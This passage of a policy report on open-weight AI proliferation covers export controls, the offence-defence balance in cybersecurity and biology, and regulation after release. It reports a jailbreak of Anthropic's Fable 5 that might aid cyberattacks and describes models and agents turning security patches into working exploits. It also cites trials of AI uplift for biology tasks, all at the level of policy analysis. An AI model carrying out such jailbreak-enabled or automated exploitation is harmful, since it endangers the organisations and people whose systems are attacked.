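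The lag would shrink if someone stole a leading model's weights and posted them, if a follower found a much cheaper way to train, or if the leaders slowed down while the followers did not. If American companies agreed to pause, the lag would shrink unless Chinese companies joined them.

Better data could show which of these changes is happening. The most useful data would come from repeated private tests of open and closed models under the same conditions, with results for each dangerous ability as well as an average. Developers would also need to report when they first saw an ability internally, even if they never released the model. To find out whether small groups are becoming able to train such models themselves, researchers would need to know the full cost of the followers' work, including failed experiments and the final training run. Because one company's release can cut the lag by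 months in a day, researchers should also record how far behind the second- and third-best open developers are. If they are close behind, persuading the leading open developer to stop publishing would gain very little time.

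## Whether export controls can slow the spread

Governments that want a longer lag have relied mostly on export controls, which are rules on which goods, services, technology and information may cross a border (Cremean, 2026, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*). Between June and November 2026, the United States and China applied or proposed such rules for AI chips, models that customers use over the internet, and model weights. Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. No American control stops a developer from publishing weights, and only China has proposed one that might.

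### What a licence covers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can put a type of item on a control list, or require a licence for anything that will serve a forbidden purpose, such as a hostile country's military intelligence. It can also tell a single company in a confidential letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs a licence.

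Sharing controlled technology within the United States can count as an export. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer from India who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule matters a great deal to AI companies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories as high as 70%, though many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't cover.

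American export law also exempts published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exception to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. The exception also has a practical basis, because a licence names a recipient and a file that anyone can download has no particular recipient.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time, as part of a wider set of rules called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the National Law Review, a developer needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, but published weights were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve exports to a group of favoured countries and refuse the rest. A company could therefore have needed permission to copy its weights to its own data centre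 in India, while a rival could publish an equally capable model on Hugging Face for anyone in the world to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its name from this result.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In November 2026, BIS formally removed the entry for model weights from the US export control list, which now covers neither open nor closed weights.

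Congress could require a licence to publish weights, but the law would probably face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. The law would also not reach its main target, the strongest open-weight models, because they come from China. The United States could not count on its allies' existing rules to make up for this. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, finds that states can interpret their shared export control standards differently when applying them to AI models.

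### Chips and the rule on remote access

Chips suit export controls much better than weights do, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. BIS has expanded its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in stages since October 2022, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel may not sell their most advanced products to China. But in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the US government made licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 possible again. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not the company's newest.

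Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the better chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China can't be in an all-out race, since a country in one wouldn't refuse that chip. But Beijing may have preferred a year of slower progress to continued dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

The older rules also left a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet. BIS moved to close that gap on 19 November with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's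 subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Data centres that already sell this much computing to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s.

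That is enough to run 23 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each, or to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5, which took about four million chip-hours, in a little over seven months. A Chinese company can still do useful work abroad without anyone needing a licence, but it can't train a frontier model there at a competitive speed. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one, so splitting a large job between two linked sites doesn't get round the limit. But enforcement depends on somebody discovering the link, and the exporter is liable only if it knows how the customer will use the chips.

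The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS cited the risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The list shows where officials suspect smuggling but not how much occurs, which is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave no record.

### What the chip controls have done to Chinese laboratories

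Kyle Chan testified to the House committee on competition with China that Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, lack the compute of their American competitors. He attributed this to the export controls, the weaker performance and short supply of Chinese chips, and much less money. The companies have responded by getting more out of each chip, for example by dividing models into experts, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls compute a "real constraint" with "real workarounds".

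Chinese chips are one of those workarounds. They have been good enough to run models for some time, but training is harder because tens of thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing. China AI Dispatch's *The harder half* argues that the controls were always a bet that Chinese chips would struggle with training, and that this bet is weakening. By its own account, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0 on a very large cluster of specialised AI chips without relying on Nvidia. A model's size is a poor guide to its quality. The cost of training and the number of failed attempts would be more informative.

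Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. They add that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This is a weak measure of ability, since OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, by contrast credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

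If training costs fall threefold a year, export controls that halve a laboratory's compute would delay a given result by about eight months, and controls that cut compute by a quarter would delay it by about three months. These rough estimates are probably too high, because laboratories that are behind have other ways to catch up. A delay of a few months is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

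Chip controls may also encourage Chinese developers to release their models openly. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that many keep their models open to gain users. Open weights also pass the cost of computing on to those users, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. The November rule could strengthen that incentive by making overseas computing harder to rent. If so, the policy would slightly delay each Chinese model but make it more likely that everyone can download it.

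### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to a hosted frontier model, one that stays on the developer's machines. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it was the first frontier model to be restricted this way. Anthropic had given officials an early look at the model and worked with them to reduce its risks before release.

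The trouble over Fable 5 started three days after the model became available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to a researcher at Amazon who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Anthropic considered it minor. By the company's account, the researcher had asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, as customers do every day. The think tank R Street notes that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, against which the government took no action.

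On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

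Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the letter, and published its weights three days later. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) cites two evaluations in which GLM-5.2 matched or approached the leading American models in the kind of hacking that had worried officials.

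That headline overstates the case. CAISI's own assessment put GLM-5.2 level with a Claude model from February, so Mythos 5 could still do things that no downloadable model could. The better argument against the order is that the jailbreak seems to have exposed only abilities that older models already had. The government did get the extra safeguards, but it is not known whether they have stopped any attacks or whether Anthropic would have added them if the government had simply asked.

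### Whether an answer is an export

The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order barred all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. According to the Harvard essay, it probably doesn't. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Anthropic's customers never see the weights, design or source code.

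Commerce could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, so giving them access amounts to a slow release. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. With effort, a skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make selling a program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make selling access to a chatbot a release.

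The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a particular answer from a model could itself be controlled technology. An essay in Just Security gives the example of a schematic for a missile guidance system, which is equally dangerous in a leaked document and in a chat window. Under this theory, a developer would have to filter certain answers but could keep selling the model to foreigners. This approach would have fit the stated worry much better than a ban on everyone without an American passport or residence permit, though it wouldn't help with open weights.

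A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The reversal a week later made the case much less urgent, and the legal question remains unsettled.

### What foreign customers learned

HGM Legal's *Global AI shut down*, written for businesses in New Zealand, describes the episode as an 18-day outage of a critical supplier, imposed by a foreign government. It advises companies to consider whether to use open-weight models. Competitors drew attention to the same risk. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

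Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to Washington. But models take time to train, so the order may explain the advertising better than it explains the models themselves. It is unclear how many customers left. No future order can cut off those who did move to open weights, which weakens a policy that depends on being able to cut users off.

### China's draft of 16 October

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of controlled technologies on 16 October 2026. It would ban the export of 14 more technologies and require companies to get permission to export another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the others cover solar power and biomedicine, including methods of making pathogens more dangerous.

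EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's draft controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, lists two further bans, on the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and on AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government work. The restricted list includes some AI chip designs. An industry researcher quoted in the newspaper describes the approach to language models as a ban on "core" models and licences for "important" ones.

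The United States and China take opposite approaches to export controls. In June, Washington treated an answer sent over the internet as an export, while its rules exempt published weights. Beijing's proposal would leave online access alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation that a foreign customer could use a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface without an export licence, but installing a large model on servers abroad could require one. A Chinese company running the model in its own foreign data centre would get easier treatment.

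The Chinese line is the more sensible of the two for preventing misuse, because a company can close an account but can't retrieve a file once someone has downloaded it. Chinese officials also want to keep valuable technology from leaving the country, and an academic quoted by Global Times worries about foreigners "cherry-picking" it.

The draft is ambiguous about the most important case here, a Chinese company that wants to publish the weights of a new frontier model. The controls exclude technology that is already public, so they would not cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. For new open-source exports, the ministry has mentioned "facilitating measures" that could include automatic licences. Such licences would do little more than record each release, but officials would learn of it before the upload, while they could still stop it.

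Part of the system took effect on 16 October, and companies must now register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry. On 22 October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So far, the new procedure hasn't visibly stopped any company.

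The final version could be stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's delegation that month that they had felt no pressure to close their models. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

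### Where a licence can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. He accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them.

R Street sets a stricter condition, that the chokepoint must be physical. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number and visit the building it went to, but an online customer can fake their location, and an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. The June order is a partial counterexample, since it took effect within hours. Anthropic's servers worked well as a chokepoint for switching the models off, but not for separating Americans from foreigners, which is what Commerce had asked for.

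A chokepoint therefore has to separate what the government wants to block from what it wants to allow, and the government has to act there before the capability is copied. Controls on chip sales meet both conditions if the aim is to slow a rival's training. They don't if the aim is to keep a terrorist group from running a downloaded model, because the group needs only a few dozen chips for an afternoon. Controls on developers uploading model weights would meet both conditions if the aim is to prevent misuse. American export law doesn't restrict these uploads, but China's draft might.

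| Control | Whom it delays | Whom it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, with the November rule | Chinese developers training frontier models, probably by months | Anyone running published weights | Stronger Chinese chipmakers, and perhaps more open releases |
| The June order on hosted models | Anthropic's customers, for 18 days | Users of rival and open models | Foreign trust; Americans lost access too |
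| China's draft, if applied strictly to open weights | Everyone outside China who waits for Chinese releases | Holders of weights already published; online customers | Foreign users and influence for China |

In principle, the Chinese control could do the most for nonproliferation, because without Chinese models the lag in early December would have been nearly twice as long. But the United States can't impose it, and China has good commercial reasons to apply it lightly. American restrictions on American open models would do much less. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting those models down would mostly steer the world's users towards Chinese ones.

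These judgements would be firmer if Chinese laboratories disclosed how much compute they use and where it is, if BIS published how many remote-access licences it grants after the 90 days run out in February 2027, and if there were a credible range for the number of smuggled chips. The most useful evidence on China's draft would be the ministry's decision on the first open release it considers dangerous, especially if the model was trained to find vulnerabilities.

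## Whether shared capabilities help attackers or defenders more

If export controls can delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more once both have it. Its spread is tolerable if defenders gain more, but even burdensome restrictions may be justified if attackers do. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. It differs between kinds of conflict, so software and biology need to be assessed separately.

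### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance shifts as both sides put in more effort. Take a hospital that runs a program with ten flaws nobody has found yet. An attacker and the program's supplier both look for them, and each finds flaws at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the supplier has missed it. If there are *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

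*S = A × (N − D) / N*

| Flaws that each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits until each side has found half of them, and the defender benefits after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker gains at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. As the search continues, the defender finds so many that few are left to exploit. An article in War on the Rocks describes the end point, where the defender has found every flaw.

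The last few flaws matter more than the table suggests, because an attacker may need only one. If each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the supplier has missed one, and the attacker has a 90% chance of knowing it. The attacker had the same chance of having a way in when each side had found only one flaw. Finding more flaws therefore does little to protect the supplier until it has found nearly all of them, unless a break-in requires several flaws at once.

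The model makes two simplifying assumptions, one that understates the defender's chances and one that overstates them. The first is that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might overlap more than human searchers do. Open weights should increase the overlap, since both sides can run the same AI model. The second assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add some with almost every release. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated bug-finding was ambiguous. In the long run, it would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

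### Whether anyone can fix the weakness

The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, which leaves out the step of fixing it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines that step as part of whether publishing research that criminals could misuse leads to more misuse or less. Publication helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if a good remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it without too great a burden.

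A researcher who publishes one of the ten flaws at the hospital probably does some good, because the supplier can write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Publishing a flaw in the hospital's door locks is less likely to help. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He knew of no complete remedy except giving up master keys, so each building would have had to replace its locks by hand.

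Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can exploit social habits, which can't be fixed with a software patch. For example, criminals had already deceived a company by imitating a chief executive's voice by phone, and people will keep recognising each other by voice.

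They also argued that publication gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a model's weights extends this zone to people who could never have paid to train a model. A model that carries out the work itself extends the zone further, to people who could not have applied the knowledge either.

### Security fixes as clues for attackers

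Open-source programmers usually publish a fix before users receive it in an update, so anyone can compare the old code with the new and try to work out what was wrong. Security specialists call the time between the fix and the update the patch gap. Until recently, few attackers had the time and skill to exploit it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe a test they ran with colleagues at Epoch AI. They gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and used a setup that an unsophisticated hacker might use. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and the computing cost about $1,000 per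 version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers called the task a security exercise, and no company that hosted the model refused to run it.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. A criminal would also have to prepare, but only once.

The six successes are also not independent of one another. To defeat the most recent versions, the model had to combine a published fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it on 27 October, and later versions should be harder to attack. When an attacker needs more than one flaw, as here, finding most of them does help the defender.

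Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks using better instructions or a newer model might succeed. They make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

Criminals have also begun using AI to turn security patches into attacks. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that no human took part in this step. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that such tools work faster but leave obvious traces. These traces give defenders a better chance of noticing the attack, though perhaps not before it succeeds.

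Keeping fixes private until developers can ship them, as Epoch advises, may not be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. Volunteers coordinating a repair across several projects can hardly prevent rumours, so shipping fixes faster is a more dependable defence than secrecy.

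### How long installation takes

Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but most organisations take much longer to repair their systems. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose to 43 days, from 32 the year before (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Some 13,000 organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as already in use by attackers, down from 38%.

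Verizon attributes the slowdown to a sharp rise in the number of flaws. AI probably contributed little to that rise, because the data predate the models that find flaws in bulk. Those models will add to the number of flaws that need fixing.

The damage from slow repair depends on how fast attackers work. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites a 2017 RAND study which found that professionals needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days in Epoch's successful attacks. The table subtracts the attacker's time from the defender's, assuming both start when the fix becomes public.

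| Time until the fix is installed | Days exposed if an exploit takes 22 days | If it takes 2 days | If it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 21 | 41 | 42.5 |
| 32 days | 10 | 30 | 31.5 |
| 7 days | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For an organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix, the fall in attackers' time from 22 days to two nearly doubles the exposure, from 21 days to 41. Attackers getting even faster could add only two more days, so most of this harm has already happened. Faster installation could still remove almost all of it, because an organisation that installs fixes within a day is nearly as safe from this kind of attack as it was before.

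The median repair also takes much less time than the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. Early access for defenders can therefore protect a typical organisation against a typical flaw if someone writes the fix promptly, but it doesn't help with flaws that organisations leave open indefinitely.

The most skilled attackers don't wait for a fix. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. By 2025, attacks began on average a week before disclosure. State hackers and ransomware gangs had thus overtaken defenders before AI agents could do this work, and the agents let more people join them.

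### Earlier tools that armed both sides

Attackers and defenders have had access to the same automated tools before. Programs called fuzzers, which anyone can use, feed software vast numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016 and has helped to fix thousands of flaws as a result. Metasploit, which appeared in 2003, collected ready-made exploits in one package. It became a standard tool that companies use to test their own defences, despite fears that it would arm every amateur.

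Ezra and Zhang doubt that this history will simply repeat itself. Metasploit made it easy to *use* an exploit, but somebody still had to write it, choose a target and run the attack, and AI agents are starting to do all of those jobs. In 2004, Microsoft could also protect much of the world by updating one product, Windows, to turn on a firewall by default. Today's exposed systems come from thousands of suppliers, and millions of these systems no longer get updates.

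A closer precedent is WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of malicious software built on an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. It disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, even though Microsoft had issued a fix 59 days earlier. Today's median repair time is shorter than that, so the victims were in the slower half of organizations to install fixes. Slower organizations would probably be the victims again.

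An attack in August 2026 followed that pattern. According to the security company GreyNoise, whose account Ezra and Zhang summarise, one person used a few hundred AI agents running on a cheap open-weight model to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of them were schools. Such organisations used to be protected mainly by being too small to be worth a skilled attacker's time.

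Forecasts of whether shared capabilities will help attackers or defenders more can go wrong by assuming that defenders won't adapt. *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made it far easier to shoot a president. Anyone who considered only the rifles would have predicted a wave of assassinations, but bodyguards changed their methods. The analogy fits Google or a large bank better than a school that runs an old print server, because the school is less able to adapt.

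Well-staffed defenders have reason for optimism. After Mozilla made 271 repairs with Mythos Preview, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Six months later, GLM-5.3 defeated six Firefox releases in a row. Holley may still be right that defenders can win in the end, but those repairs were not enough, and each later repair gave attackers a new clue.

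GLM-5.3 has helped defenders too. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports Z.ai's claim that Chinese security teams used it to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic criticise the model's release but accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems. Neither source reports how many of the flaws have been fixed.

### How much models help with biology

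Researchers use harmless substitutes to test whether AI helps people make a biological weapon, because they can't let participants try to make one. The results depend heavily on whether the participants work at a computer or at a laboratory bench.

Models help a great deal with biology tasks done at a computer. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) is a set of difficult questions about solving practical problems in the laboratory. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) measured what people could do with such models. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert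 scores.

AI models gave novices little clear advantage in laboratory work in a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports that 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.6.

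There is less evidence about people who already have training. In an OpenAI trial from January 2024, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. The pattern still deserves attention because it matches the Goldilocks zone. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality may gain more from an adviser than a beginner who can't yet handle the equipment.

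All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much stronger. Better text instructions may not improve a novice's manual skill, but a model that can watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes might.

### Whether defence takes years

Hong's trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that an attacker still needs practical skill, at least with 2025 models. The trial has little bearing on Amodei's claim that a defence against a weaponised virus would take years to deploy.

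Vaccines can take much longer to deploy than to design. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Western regulators authorised the first vaccines only that December, and much of the world waited far longer. AI can speed up design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery take up most of the time. For some viruses there may be no vaccine at all, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example.

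In biology, AI speeds up thinking for both attackers and defenders, but physical work then slows both of them down. The attacker has to do that work successfully only once, while the defender has to repeat it for millions or billions of people, as when making and giving a vaccine. In software, the difficult part of a repair is often writing the patch, which then costs almost nothing to copy, just like a dangerous model.

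Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their account of missiles suggests how the model might apply. More effort eventually favours defence only if the defender can cover every route of attack. They doubted that a warship could ever surround itself with enough interceptors, so larger numbers of missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. Vaccines that each target one virus seem to have the same limitation, because there are many possible viruses. Air filters and good masks seem to come closer to full coverage, since they work against almost anything airborne, including viruses nobody has thought of. A country that wants to shift the balance in biology towards defence should probably spend more on these general defences than on guessing the next pathogen.

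Small increases in an attacker's chances also matter more when the stakes are high. If ten groups seriously attempted a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success without AI, the chance of at least one success would be 9.6%. That would rise to 13% if AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.4, the figure from the lab bench, and to about 33% if AI multiplied it by four, the figure from the computer tasks. Neither multiplier comes from a real attack, and AI might also tempt more groups to try. But even the smaller rise would be grave if each success could kill millions, whereas a similar rise in successful hacks of computer systems would be expensive but survivable.

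### The balance in each domain

Wide access to strong models is probably already tolerable for software that updates itself and that a capable team maintains, and it should become beneficial. The test is whether exploits get more expensive, which Epoch could measure by repeating its experiment every month with the best open model. Defenders would be winning if the cost of defeating a new Firefox release rose from $1,000 to $100,000. If Chrome could also be defeated for $1,000, even the best-staffed teams would be losing. It would also help to know how many of the same flaws attackers and defenders find when they use the same model, since the long-run case for defence depends on that overlap and nobody has published a good measurement of it.

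Attackers have the advantage against schools, hospitals and other organisations that install fixes late or run equipment that gets none. Keeping an AI model scarce for a few more months would do little for these organisations, because many of the flaws they leave open are already public. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, more than with stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's next study will cover the first year in which such AI models were common. If repairs are catching up, the share of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw should fall. A median repair time well below 43 days would also be good news, but the time taken by the slowest tenth of organisations would be more informative.

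In biology, attackers have the advantage once a competent group has a working pathogen, so the remaining protection is the difficulty of obtaining one. That justifies keeping the relevant abilities out of open models for as long as possible, even though the bench trial found no clear benefit to novices. A larger trial could weaken or strengthen the case. It would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to detect a doubling from 6.6% with reasonable reliability. It should use current models and include people with some laboratory training, who are most likely to benefit. Researchers should also track how long defenders take to protect most of the population after identifying a new virus. If that time fell from years to weeks, biology would start to resemble software, and the argument for keeping these abilities scarce would be much weaker.

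## What can still be regulated once copies are in circulation

No government can recall a model's weights after publication, but anyone who wants to misuse the model usually needs more than the file. They may have to rent chips, use an AI agent on other people's websites, or order materials from a supplier. If they cause harm, victims can sue them and investigators can warn others. Regulators can act at six points: companies that rent out computing, sites that host weights, agents acting online, liability, physical supplies, and incident reports. As of 2026, few of the rules at these points are compulsory.

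### Why computing rules weaken

Most AI rules assume that a dangerous model needs enormous computing power. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and explains why it suits regulators. Few companies can afford the data centres, so officials have few to watch. The size of a training run roughly predicts what the model will be able to do, so officials can decide before training ends which models to test. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count.

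Kembery argues that five developments undermine these advantages:

- small models that need little compute
- hidden models, which fall below a reporting threshold, go unreported or come from another jurisdiction
- augmented models, which users improve after release with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning
- decentralised computing, spread over many owners' machines
- open weights, which spare the user the cost of training

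Compute thresholds go out of date. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months (plausible range 5.3 to 13). At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 28 months (18 to 43 across the range). Something like this has already happened. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5, took little more than half the EU's threshold.

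Improving a model after training makes a threshold even less reliable. According to research that Kembery cites, better prompting and tools can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, for under 1% of the cost. A model that was safely below the threshold at release may later perform like one above it. Kembery suggests that regulators think of a high-water mark rather than a frontier, with every older model below it still in circulation.

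His argument has held up better for training models than for running them. The strongest open-weight models have grown larger since 2024, and Kimi K3 needs at least 20 common chips to run. This makes the companies that rent out chips somewhat important, at least for a while.

### Companies that rent out chips

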